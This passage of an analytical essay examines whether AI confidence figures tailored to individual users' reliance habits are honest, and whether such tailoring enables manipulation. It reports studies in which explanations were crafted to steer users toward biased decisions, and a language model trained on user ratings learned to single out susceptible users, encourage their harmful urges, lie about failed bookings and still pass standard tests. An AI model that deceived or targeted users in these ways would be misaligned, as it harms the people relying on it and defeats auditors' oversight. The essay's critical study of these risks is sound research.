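A defender can reply that honest communication should leave people with accurate beliefs. If Boyd reads 80% as 67% and 94% as 80%, then when the AI's confidence is 80%, showing 94% gives Boyd a more accurate idea of the lesion than showing 80%. On this view, a speaker who knows that a listener discounts everything by a third could speak more strongly without being dishonest.

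This reply works only if Boyd misperceives the number. But a person can know that a chance is 80% and still act as if it were lower. If Boyd does this, showing 94% produces the intended behavior by giving Boyd a false belief. A system that records only whether Boyd accepts the advice can't distinguish between these two cases and a third, in which Boyd deliberately chooses to be careful, perhaps because a wrong diagnosis would be especially harmful to this patient.

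If Boyd does misperceive the number, the altered display gives Boyd a suitable degree of confidence in the diagnosis. But it also leads Boyd to believe, falsely, that the aid's estimate is 94%, and Boyd may act on that belief or repeat it.

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) offers a standard that covers both beliefs. Under it, a sign of an AI's trustworthiness is warranted only if its creators use it truthfully and without intent to deceive, it reflects the AI's real qualities, and it leads users to trust the AI to the right degree. An altered figure might lead to the right degree of trust, but an untruthful display would still fail the standard. Even a designer who means to inform Boyd intends at least the mistake of taking the 94% for the aid's real estimate, because the method normally depends on it.

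The false belief starts to matter when the two clinicians compare screens. For the same lesion, Ames sees 72% and Boyd sees 94%. Each may wonder whether the aid received a different image or is unstable. If Ames trusts the figure on Boyd's screen, Ames will read it as 98.5%. If Boyd trusts the one on Ames's screen, Boyd will read it as 61%. Both were about 80% sure before they talked, so trusting each other's figures would make their beliefs less accurate. The defence based on accurate beliefs therefore fails when someone sees a figure designed for another user.

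A written record makes this much more likely. Suppose Boyd writes "AI confidence 94%" in the patient's notes, and their colleague Dr Cole, who takes percentages at face value, reads them a month later. Cole will think the aid is wrong about one time in 17 in cases like this, but the true rate is one in five. If the patient then gets a second opinion from Ames and learns that the aid is 72% confident, it may look as though new evidence has weakened the diagnosis, even though nobody has examined anything new.

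The record would also mislead anyone who checks the aid's performance. An auditor would find that answers marked 94% in Boyd's notes and answers marked 72% in Ames's notes were each right 80% of the time. Without knowing about the adjustments, the auditor would conclude that the aid was overconfident with Boyd and underconfident with Ames. Saving the unaltered figure in the notes would solve this problem, but that figure would differ from the one Boyd saw on the screen.

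### Agreed and disclosed adjustment

Boyd's agreement would affect whether the change is honest more than the designers' good intentions do. Suppose the designers explain that Boyd tends to give the aid too little weight, show the evidence for this, and offer to raise the displayed figures to compensate. If Boyd accepts, the designers are not lying when they display 94%, because the figure is now a signal on a scale both sides have agreed to use, rather than a claim about how often the aid is right. Similarly, 27 degrees Celsius and 81 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same weather on different scales.

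But the adjustment may then stop working. If Boyd knows the exact rule, Boyd can convert the 94% back to 80% and read that as 67%, as before. If Boyd knows only that the figure is adjusted, the adjustment may still work, but Boyd can't check whether it is the right size. Some people get to meetings on time by setting their watch five minutes fast, so a known adjustment can influence someone who chooses not to undo it. Whether this would work with confidence figures is unknown. *Learning to Trust* (2026) suggests that people can learn from experience to reinterpret a miscalibrated figure, even if no one explains how it is wrong.

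Telling users about a system's bias does not necessarily reduce their trust. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who were told how an automated target-recognition aid tended to err trusted it more than people who were not told (p = 0.04). That bias was the aid's own, however, and users could feel quite differently about learning that a system has classified them as biased and has been changing its confidence figures in response.

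Boyd's agreement also has limits. Boyd agreed to a display that would lead to a belief of about 80%. If the system has misjudged Boyd's *b*, the adjustment will differ from the one the designers described. Boyd also can't agree on behalf of Ames, Cole or the patient, who may all see the figure without knowing how to read it. At a minimum, the screen and the notes would have to mark the number as adjusted and give the original.

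A more open method is to show the true 80% and add a separate message, such as "You have tended to reject advice at this level of confidence, and it was usually right." The message addresses Boyd's habit directly, and Boyd can check it against past cases and disagree with it. It may also influence Boyd less than a changed number would, though no experiment has compared the two methods.

### The loss of a shared meaning

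The transformation Vodrahalli and colleagues tested also shows a false figure, but everyone sees the same one. If 80% always becomes 92%, staff who compare screens will see the same number, and an auditor can check past cases to find out how often answers marked 92% are right. Staff can therefore learn together what the displayed figures mean, and the hospital could even publish a conversion table.

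Tailoring removes that possibility. On Boyd's screen, 94% stands for a true 80%, while on Ames's it stands for a true 98.5%. A conversion table would need a separate column for each person. It would also need a date, because the system may revise its estimate of each person's *b*. If it raised Boyd's from 0.5 to 0.8 on Friday, the same 80% that appeared as 94% on Monday would appear as 85%. Boyd might conclude that the aid's confidence in such cases had fallen, when only its estimate of Boyd had changed.

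On any one screen with a fixed *b*, a higher displayed figure still means higher model confidence, so Boyd can still rank two lesions by it. Anyone who knows Boyd's *b* can also recover the original number. But a reader who finds "94%" in a patient's notes, without knowing whose screen it came from, can't tell whether the aid would be wrong one time in five or one time in 65.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, measured how much this difference between recoverable and lost information can matter. They studied a language model that earned a fee whenever a user gave it a task, whether or not it succeeded. They told the model its true chance of success, but it still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that this way of reporting destroyed 68% of what the user could have gained by delegating tasks. About 71% of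 that loss came from information the reports left out, so even a user who understood exactly how the model exaggerated could not have recovered it. A user who interpreted the reports correctly could have recovered the rest.

A personal adjustment need not destroy information in this way for Boyd, because it can be reversed. For everyone else, the adjusted figure is ambiguous unless it is shown with the adjustment that was made. Clinicians use the aid's confidence to explain decisions to each other and to patients, and hospitals use it to decide whether the aid is working. A number adjusted for one reader is poorly suited to those purposes, even if that reader has agreed to the change and makes better decisions because of it.

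## How users change in response to a tailored display

A system measures a person's reliance habit under one display and then replaces that display. Suppose Dr Ames accepts nearly every recommendation from an aid, so the aid starts showing 72% whenever its model confidence is 80%. Ames keeps using the aid, learns whether some of its answers were right, and forms new expectations about what its figures mean. After a few weeks, Ames may check the advice more or less often than before. The reliance estimate describes how Ames responded to the old display, so changing the display can make the estimate wrong.

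### Careful users who did not learn to check

Something like this seems to have happened in Swaroop and colleagues' second alien-puzzle experiment, among participants classified as careful based on the probe questions. In an exploratory analysis of the second half of the session, these participants accepted 41% of wrong recommendations under the policy designed for them, compared with 18% under random help.

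The researchers think the two groups learned different ways of using the AI. Someone who checks that a recommended medicine works, without looking for a better one, will accept many second-best medicines but few wrong ones. Careful users with random help fitted this pattern, accepting 55% of second-best recommendations and 18% of wrong ones. Under the tailored policy, people accepted a similar share of second-best recommendations (51%), but their strategies varied much more. Some checked the advice, some accepted it without checking, and some ignored the AI, which made them much slower.

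The timing of the advice may explain part of the gap. The tailored policy always showed careful users wrong advice before they answered, while random help sometimes showed it afterward. But careful users in the first experiment saw the same tailored policy and accepted only 22% of wrong recommendations. They had spent ten minutes with random help before the switch, compared with about six in the second experiment, and Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the shorter period was too short for users to learn to check. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two experiments classified people differently. Tailoring itself may not be the cause, because careful users also relied more on the AI when its advice always came first.

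If the researchers are right, the system classified some people correctly at minute six, then gave them help that made the classification wrong. They recommend modelling each person's use of the AI as it changes. Full reinforcement learning could do this, but they warn that the model may be hard to train on noisy human behaviour.

### Learning what a figure means

People can also learn to reinterpret the confidence figure. In *Learning to Trust*, 200 people each watched 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each one, an AI named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence, and the participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence figure could help. The AI was right half the time, and the researchers randomly assigned each person one of four versions of it:

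| AI's confidence | Typical figure when right | Typical figure when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first ten trials | Participants' accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident versions as with the standard one. Even with the reversed version, where a high confidence figure signaled a wrong answer, average accuracy rose well above chance.

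The researchers explain the learning with a model of how people translate a displayed figure into a belief about the AI's accuracy:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *t* + *w* × log-odds of displayed confidence

Here *t* is *baseline trust*, which raises or lowers every figure, and *w* is *confidence sensitivity*, which measures how strongly a person's belief responds to differences between figures. In the earlier log-odds example, the personal factors of 1.5 for Ames and 0.5 for Dr Boyd are values of *w*, with *t* at zero.

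After each trial, the person compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the accuracy they expected. The difference is the prediction error, δ, and it changes both quantities:

*t* ← *t* + α₁δ

*w* ← *w* + α₂δ × log-odds of displayed confidence

The learning rates α₁ and α₂ vary between people, and each can differ for right and wrong answers. If someone expects 90% accuracy and the AI is wrong, δ is −0.9, so both *t* and *w* fall. If the AI is right, δ is only +0.1.

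According to the fitted model, people started with a *t* of about 0.6, so they treated a displayed 50% as roughly 65%. With the overconfident AI, *t* fell to −1.9 and *w* rose to nearly 3. By the last trial, they treated a displayed 50% as about 13%. With the underconfident AI, *t* rose to 2.5.

With the reversed version, 44% of participants failed to exceed 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% for each of the other versions. The *w* of those who failed ended close to zero, so they had stopped using the figure without learning to read it backwards. When the AI was wrong, successful learners changed their *w* about 30 times as fast as the others did.

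Learning was unusually easy in this experiment, which took about nine minutes. An ideal observer could have reached 97% accuracy from the confidence figure alone, a much clearer signal than most real displays give. Participants also had no useful judgement of their own to weigh against the AI's.

### Fixed and changing distortions

Users can learn to correct for a distortion that stays the same and keeps the figures in order, at least if they find out whether the AI was right. Suppose an aid adds 1 to the log-odds of every figure, so that 80% becomes 91.6%. For answers shown at 91.6%, a user who takes percentages at face value would at first expect about eight wrong in 100 but get 20. Once the user's baseline trust has fallen by 1 in log-odds, the distortion has no effect. If the designers then add another 1 to restore it, the display will show 97% for the same answers and the user will have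 to learn again.

A tailored display changes its rule as its estimate of the user changes. In the earlier example, when Boyd's estimated factor rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the true confidence behind a displayed 94% rose from 80% to 90%. Boyd's experience with answers marked 94% then mixes outcomes from both rules, and nothing on the screen shows when the rule changed. *Learning to Trust* kept each person's version of the AI fixed, so it can't show how well people would cope with a changing rule.

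People may be slow to notice changes in an AI's reliability. In a small chatbot trial by Ding and colleagues, users' estimated trust changed little when planted flaws made the chatbot less reliable.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment on how people react to a temporary fault in an AI. Each participant saw 60 invented questions with an AI's answer and confidence. For each one, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then learned the outcome. For one group, the AI's answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong but had confidence of at least 70%, and then the AI went back to normal.

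The group that saw the fault bet about five cents on average, compared with seven in a group that never saw it. Over the last 20 questions, their ability to judge the AI's answers had largely recovered. They were correct 90% of the time, compared with 92% for the other group, but they still bet only 5.3 cents to the other group's 6.8. Five correct answers given with very low confidence lowered bets less than five wrong answers given with high confidence.

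Vodrahalli and colleagues found that exaggerated confidence improved decisions, but Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the study did not examine effects over time. The gain might shrink as users encounter confident errors. For the same reason, raising Boyd's figures looks riskier than lowering Ames's. Of 100 answers marked 94% on Boyd's screen, 20 would be wrong, rather than the six that figure implies. If Boyd reads 94% as 80%, Boyd will expect that many errors. But if Boyd reads the figure correctly and rejects advice for some other reason, the altered display will give Boyd a new reason for distrust.

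### Changes in self-confidence

The confidence an AI displays can also affect how sure people are of their own answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%.

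While the AI was present, people's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's, even though they gave those answers before seeing its advice on each question. Part of the shift remained in the final stage, when people worked without the AI. It was no longer statistically significant among the half of participants who were told the right answer after every question.

People did not become more accurate as their confidence changed. On their own they were right about 64% of the time, so most of those whose confidence moved towards 80% were becoming more overconfident. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17, but this correlation had disappeared by the later stages.

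No group worked through all 120 questions without the AI, and none saw an AI with a different average confidence. Since most people started below 80%, some of the rise may reflect growing familiarity with the task. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) included a group without advice in an event-planning task and found that receiving advice did not affect people's confidence on a later unaided task. But its participants received advice on only two tasks, compared with 40 questions in the income experiment.

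If users' self-confidence does drift with the displayed figures, the drift counteracts the tailoring. The system shows Ames lower figures so that Ames will accept less advice, but Ames's self-confidence may fall too, and people who are less sure of their own answers tend to accept more advice. Boyd sees higher figures, may become more self-confident, and may then reject more advice. At the rate found in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, a five-point drift would reduce Boyd's intended gain by two or three points.

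Li and colleagues suggest pairing overconfident users with an AI that expresses less confidence. If Boyd rejects advice out of overconfidence, their proposal would lower the confidence shown to Boyd, while a correction for under-reliance would raise it. Knowing how often Boyd rejects advice isn't enough to determine which change would help.

### The lost learning signal

A correction that fits the user perfectly has a different drawback, which is that the user doesn't learn to read other displays correctly. When Ames sees 72% and reads it as 80%, Ames expects 20 wrong answers in 100 and gets 20. The average prediction error is zero, so Ames has no reason to change, and *w* stays at 1.5. If the department then buys a second tool that shows its true accuracy of 80%, Ames still reads this as 89% and expects 11 wrong answers in 100, but gets 20.

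If the display had been unaltered from the start, Ames could have learned from that mismatch. Answers marked 80% would have produced an average prediction error of −0.09, lowering *w*. If Ames's learning rate were 0.1, a moderate value for the participants in *Learning to Trust*, and only *w* changed, *w* would fall from 1.5 to 1.25, halfway to an accurate reading, after about 26 such answers with known outcomes.

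It is unknown how much of Ames's habit would carry over to a new tool, but people do carry expectations from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI to correct grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Someone whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. These were beliefs about one AI's overall accuracy, though, not about what its confidence figures meant.

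Correcting users' reliance can keep them from learning when to trust the AI only if they would otherwise have learned it, which depends on feedback. In the third experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed four questions with a chatbot that was right every time or wrong every time. On a fifth question, which they had already answered correctly and with high confidence, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. Among people who had learned the right answer after each conversation, the chatbot that had been right persuaded 67%, and the one that had been wrong persuaded 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could explain.

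If a diagnosis takes months to confirm, Ames would learn little from an unaltered display, so correcting it takes away little learning. A correction takes away the most learning in work where outcomes arrive quickly, which is also where Ames would be most likely to improve without one.

Quick feedback doesn't guarantee learning either. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the 7,200 trials from their experiment, in which people rated the AI's future accuracy from 0 to 100 after learning each outcome. In 67.3% of trials, the rating did not change. On average, people seemed to revise their beliefs about half as much as Bayes' rule would require (a slope of 0.494), but among the ratings that changed, the slope was 0.949, close to the full amount.

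The second slope leaves out every occasion when people kept their rating unchanged, so it doesn't show that they learn almost perfectly. An unchanged rating may also hide a small change of mind, since people often round their answers. But although both groups started about equally far from the AI's real accuracy, those who never moved the slider in 30 trials ended about 30 points off, compared with 21 points for everyone else. Larger surprises made a change more likely. AI literacy, need for cognition and general trust in automation did not predict whose ratings would stay flat during a task, so a designer would struggle to identify in advance which users could do without a correction.

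### Correcting the display or training the person

Correcting the display works immediately and requires nothing of Ames, but it depends on an accurate estimate and helps only while Ames is using that aid. Training takes time and might fail, but what Ames learns could also be useful with other tools.

Training that consists mainly of explanation has had discouraging results. In the 2024 experiments by Li and colleagues, warnings and practice feedback led people to reject more correct advice from an overconfident AI and did not fix their under-reliance on an underconfident one. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items for survival, and a lesson in AI literacy had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final rankings.

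Repeated practice with known outcomes has better support, mainly from *Learning to Trust*. Feedback helped participants less in the 2024 experiments, which may be because they also had their own answers to defend, whereas participants in *Learning to Trust* only had to judge the AI. No published experiment appears to have compared such practice with a corrected display and then moved both groups to an unfamiliar tool. Such an experiment would need to measure people's skill, their reliance and their ability to judge their own performance, because *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) argues that these can change separately. For example, Ames might learn what 80% confidence means without getting better at recognising a bad diagnosis.

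A hospital could run the training on old cases with confirmed diagnoses. Ames would see the aid's real confidence figure, decide, and learn the answer at once. No patient would be at risk, and the hospital wouldn't need to plant errors because the old cases already include some the aid got wrong.

Combining this training with a corrected display on live cases would be awkward, because Ames would see 80% in training and 72% at work for the same model confidence. The correction would also become too strong as the training succeeded. Ames would read the corrected 72% as 76% once Ames's *w* had fallen to 1.25, and as 72% at a *w* of 1, so the system would have to keep measuring *w* and reducing the correction. Leaving the live display unaltered avoids both problems, but Ames would keep reading 80% as 89% with real patients until the training worked.

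## Whether modelling each user makes manipulation more likely

A system that corrects how Dr Ames reads a confidence figure has to predict what Ames will believe after seeing it. Someone who wanted Ames to accept bad advice could use the same prediction. Whether this makes tailored displays more dangerous than ordinary ones depends partly on what counts as manipulation, and philosophers still disagree about that.

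### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which applies pressure that no reasonable person could be expected to resist. Manipulators often deceive, which means causing a false belief, but they can also use true statements, for example by dwelling on a minor risk until it seems large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reports no consensus on when a nudge, such as putting healthier food at eye level, becomes manipulative. Philosophers disagree, for instance, about a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate because patients are then more likely to agree to the operation.

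Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulating people as trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. For example, beliefs should be true, and attention should go to what matters for the choice.

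Suppose a system secretly shows Dr Boyd 94% instead of 80%, because Boyd reads high figures as lower than they are. This influence is hidden and targeted, so it meets most of Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, although it offsets a weakness rather than exploiting one. The result is mixed by Noggle's standard, because the altered figure corrects one of Boyd's beliefs but makes another false. Openly telling Boyd that past advice at this confidence level was usually right would not count as manipulation by either standard.

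Both definitions assume a manipulator with a purpose, which software may lack. The encyclopedia describes an alternative by the philosopher Michael Klenk, who treats manipulation as a kind of negligence in which someone influences people without caring whether the method shows them real reasons. This fits a designer who rewards a system whenever users accept its advice and never checks how it gets them to accept it.

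A good aim doesn't automatically justify manipulation either. Many philosophers think that manipulation usually counts against an action but that stronger reasons can outweigh it. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man manipulates a friend who is tempted to return to an abusive partner. He may be justified, but an honest method would have been better if one would have worked. By the same reasoning, designers who secretly correct Boyd's display would have to show both that the correction improves diagnoses and that the open message works much less well.

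### The argument against individual models

The case for worrying more about a display when it is tailored has five premises:

1. The system holds a model of how this person forms beliefs.
2. It chooses what to display for the effect on those beliefs.
3. The person can't easily tell.
4. The same model could serve other aims.
5. Errors and abuse are harder to see when everyone sees something different.

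If all five are true, tailoring gives whoever controls the display a better tool for manipulation and makes its misuse harder to catch, but that doesn't mean anyone is misusing it.

Current systems meet the first premise only loosely. A reliance estimate may be a single label based on two probe questions, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer a user's trust from the course of a session. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that appeals to authority or urgency changed how far people complied with a language model on comparable tasks, and concludes that a user's vulnerability is not necessarily fixed. This limits how much a system can learn about Ames that will stay true, but a system that controls the wording could also create a vulnerable moment instead of waiting for one.

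Exploiting users also takes a less accurate model than helping them safely does. Suppose half of all users are overreliers who accept 80% of wrong advice, and the other half accept 20%. A dishonest vendor who recommends a bad product to random users succeeds 50% of the time. If the vendor can classify 70% of users correctly and approaches only the apparent overreliers, it succeeds 62% of the time. Most of the users it misjudges say no, which does the vendor little harm. An honest designer's mistakes do more harm. In the earlier example of personal confidence figures, 70% accuracy was too low for tailoring to beat a uniform display on logarithmic loss.

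It is uncertain how much personal information adds to persuasion. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-4 argued more persuasively when it had personal details about its opponent, and in which personalized messages worked better than generic ones. But it also cites a study in which tailoring political messages to their readers added little. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) sees a greater danger, although it favours personalization. It argues that a model of someone's values and biases would reveal which framings could overcome their resistance, and that a system could gradually shift their preferences in a commercially useful direction. These possible effects have not yet been measured.

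### Explanations chosen only for their effect

Nearly everyone who communicates chooses words for their effect, so the second premise applies to far more than tailored displays. It becomes a serious concern when the effect alone determines what people see. The system Li and Yin (2024) built in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* comes close to this.

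Li and Yin worked with explanations that score each piece of information by how far it pushed the AI towards or away from its answer. If an AI predicts that someone earns more than $50,000 a year, for example, education might have a high positive score. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, calculate these scores from the AI's behaviour. Li and Yin replaced them with scores chosen to steer the reader.

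They first collected decisions from 272 people, who each judged 15 cases with an AI's recommendation and explanation. For each of four tasks, they trained a small neural network, *H*, to predict a person's decision from the case *x*, the AI's recommendation *y* and the explanation *e*. They then picked a target decision and searched for a new explanation, *e′*, that minimized

prediction loss between *H*(*x*, *y*, *e′*) and the target decision

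The search started from random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted the target decision or the search reached its step limit. The only other requirement was that the sum of the scores still supported the AI's recommendation. The search never used the AI model, so the explanation gave no information about how the AI had reached its answer.

In the hostile version, the target answer depended on group membership. The explanations pushed people to judge that men had high incomes and women low ones, that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't, and that Democratic-leaning texts were biased and Republican-leaning ones weren't. In the fourth task, they pushed people to call a text toxic if it targeted white people and harmless if it targeted Black people. In the benign version, the target was the answer from a statistical method that combines human and AI judgements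 and was generally more accurate than either alone.

Li and Yin tested the explanations on another 1,189 participants. Of these, 603 saw ordinary LIME or SHAP explanations, 310 saw hostile ones and 276 saw benign ones.

| Task | AI's accuracy | Network's accuracy in predicting people's decisions | Fairness with hostile explanations | Accuracy with benign explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | 74% | Worse (p < 0.05) | Better |
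| Reoffending | 62% | 79% | Worse (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Biased text | 79% | 65% | Worse (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Toxic text | 86% | 76% | Marginally worse (p < 0.1) | No significant change |

They measured fairness by comparing groups on two kinds of mistake, false positives and false negatives. The hostile explanations had a real effect, but the reported harm appeared only in false negatives for biased text and only in false positives for the other tasks. The benign explanations may have failed on toxic text because people were already right more than 80% of the time.

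Participants rated the altered explanations about as highly as the ordinary ones for transparency, usefulness and several other qualities. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. Their evidence falls slightly short of this, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and the survey asked for ratings, not whether participants suspected a problem. But a clinician who uses a single aid also has nothing to compare it to. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* describes a similar result by Sabour and colleagues, who gave AI advisers a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% of people would otherwise have chosen the worse option, that increase would raise the share to between 56% and 67%.

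The experiment also directly supports the premise that a model built to help users can be used to mislead them. Li and Yin used the same network and search for both purposes and changed only the target decision, so an organisation that has modelled its users to help them has already done most of the work of building a model to mislead them.

However, these networks modelled people in general and did not require information about any individual participant. A display that treats everyone alike can therefore still manipulate them, and banning personal estimates would not have prevented the harm. A reliance estimate may also be less useful for unrelated purposes than it sounds, because reliance habits depend on the task. Ames's record with skin lesions would be little help in predicting which car Ames would buy. Abuse is more plausible within the same work, for instance if a drug company paid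 the aid's vendor to favour its cream and the vendor knew which clinicians rarely checked the aid's advice.

### Targeting that nobody planned

A system can also learn to single out vulnerable people without anyone intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated users' ratings, similar to thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs. Some simulated users rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged their urges, while others preferred sound advice.

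Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. At first, the descriptions implied that these users were gullible, but the result held without that hint. The researchers trained the model to maximise its ratings, and it could earn the highest ratings only by treating the two groups differently.

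Attempts to prevent such behaviour were only partly successful. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up as much as three quarters of it. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In a booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking.

The users were simulated, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show how often this happens with current commercial systems. It does show that rewarding a model for approval can lead it to target susceptible users, even without a separate estimate of each user's reliance. The model learned to identify these users during training, although its designers didn't ask for this.

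These findings also bear on whether abuse is harder to detect when each user sees something different. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. Checking real conversations would work better, but only if auditors read enough of them. If 2% of users receive harmful advice, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, has a 36% chance of missing all the harmful ones. Reading 150 conversations reduces that chance to about 5%.

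Tailoring also removes a simple warning sign of manipulation. If every clinician is supposed to see the same confidence figure for a case, two clinicians whose screens differ know that something is wrong. With tailored displays, they expect a difference and have no reason to report it.

An auditor can get around this by changing only the user. Williams and colleagues compared the model's answers to nearly identical users who differed only in character. A hospital could run one lesion through its aid with Ames's reliance estimate and then with Boyd's, and check whether the difference follows the rule the designers described. This works well when the estimate is a separate setting that an auditor can swap, but it is much harder with a chatbot that infers gullibility from how someone writes.

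### Adapting to a listener, and what the system gains

People adapt to their listeners all the time. A teacher explains fractions differently to two pupils, and a doctor may stress different facts to an anxious patient and a careless one. But a pupil can ask the teacher why, and the teacher usually wants the pupil to learn to manage alone. The comparison supports tailoring that users can question and eventually outgrow. It gives much less support to a system that secretly alters its confidence figures, which is more like a doctor quoting each patient a different survival rate for the same operation.

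Defenders of tailoring can also point out that a uniform display is not neutral, since showing Ames and Boyd the same 80% predictably leaves both with the wrong impression. This is a good reason to address the misreadings, but it doesn't justify every method of doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

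A more promising reply is that the system's aim matters. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which discusses robots that adapt to their users, argues that whether influence is manipulation depends on whose interests it serves. It warns that a system built to maximize acceptance or engagement is optimized for the same outcomes through which manipulation works, so its own measures of success can't reveal the manipulation. Designers could reward correct decisions instead.

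If the system could persuade Ames, Boyd and Dr Cole to accept all its advice in the earlier table of 100 disagreements, each would make 80 correct diagnoses.

| Clinician | Advice accepted now | Gain in acceptance | Correct diagnoses now | Change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 90 | +10 | 74 | +6 |
| Boyd | 10 | +90 | 26 | +54 |
| Cole | 74 | +26 | 90 | −10 |

A system rewarded for acceptance does best by persuading all three, even though Cole would then make ten more mistakes. Rewarding correct diagnoses instead protects Cole, who can tell good advice from bad, because the system then does best by leaving Cole alone. But it still does best by getting Ames and Boyd, who can't tell the difference, to accept everything, using any method that works, including an invented explanation.

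A third possibility is to ask users how likely the aid is to be right and reward the system when their answers match the outcomes. With the logarithmic loss described earlier, the system does best when a user is 80% sure of a diagnosis that has an 80% chance of being right, so it gains nothing by making Boyd certain. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it could still reward a false display that produces the right belief, so designers would also have to restrict which displays the system may use.

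### An adviser that manages trust

In *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace*, Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues (2026) simulated an adviser that tells construction workers when to rest or drink water. The method is troubling, although the aim looks good. The adviser tracks each worker's health and trust, with trust defined as the probability that the worker follows the next recommendation.

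Trust rises when a recommendation comes before a noticeable decline in health. It falls when the worker stays well, because the recommendation then seems unnecessary, so a worker who takes a useful break and feels fine may trust the adviser less afterwards. If the adviser stays silent, trust falls after a noticeable decline and rises when the worker stays well. Workers differ in how large a decline must be before they notice it and in how strongly their trust reacts.

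The adviser tries to minimize a weighted sum of lost health and lost productivity. In the main simulations, the two have equal weight and each break reduces productivity by 0.2. If a worker has lost 20% of full health, a break reduces the loss to 14%, while continuing to work raises it to 24%. Taking the break therefore leaves health 0.10 higher but productivity 0.20 lower, so it is worthwhile only if it brings further benefits later.

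Mollabagher and colleagues compared a short-term policy, which looks two steps ahead, with a long-term policy, which uses reinforcement learning to plan further. For many kinds of worker, the long-term policy recommended breaks early and often. With one kind of worker, this worsened trust and health at first, but both later rose above the levels achieved by the short-term policy. The long-term policy recommended fewer breaks to workers who reacted strongly. The researchers suggest that too many unnecessary recommendations would quickly lose those workers' trust.

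Any honest adviser earns trust by giving good advice. The problem begins when an adviser gives or withholds advice because of how it will affect trust. The short-term policy is the clearest example. It avoided recommending breaks to some workers because a recommendation would raise their trust, and workers with more trust would take more breaks and do less work. A worker would naturally take the adviser's silence to mean that no break was needed, when it partly reflected the employer's interest in keeping the worker on the job.

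By Noggle's standard, that silence encourages a false belief, and by Susser and colleagues' standard, the influence is hidden. An employer could avoid most of the problem by basing recommendations on health alone, or by telling workers how much weight the adviser gives to productivity. No workers took part in the study, so how real people would react to such an adviser is unknown.

### Shaping people's confidence in themselves

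A system could change people's confidence in themselves instead of their view of the AI. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering people's self-confidence when they are likely to reject correct advice and raising it when they are likely to accept wrong advice.

In the study, 121 people read short summaries of company earnings calls and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over three days. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The table covers cases where their first answer differed from the AI's.

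| Self-confidence | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 27.9% | 20.9% | 7.0 points |
| Low | 41.2% | 43.2% | −2.0 points |
| Low when the AI is right, high when it is wrong | 41.2% | 20.9% | 20.3 points |

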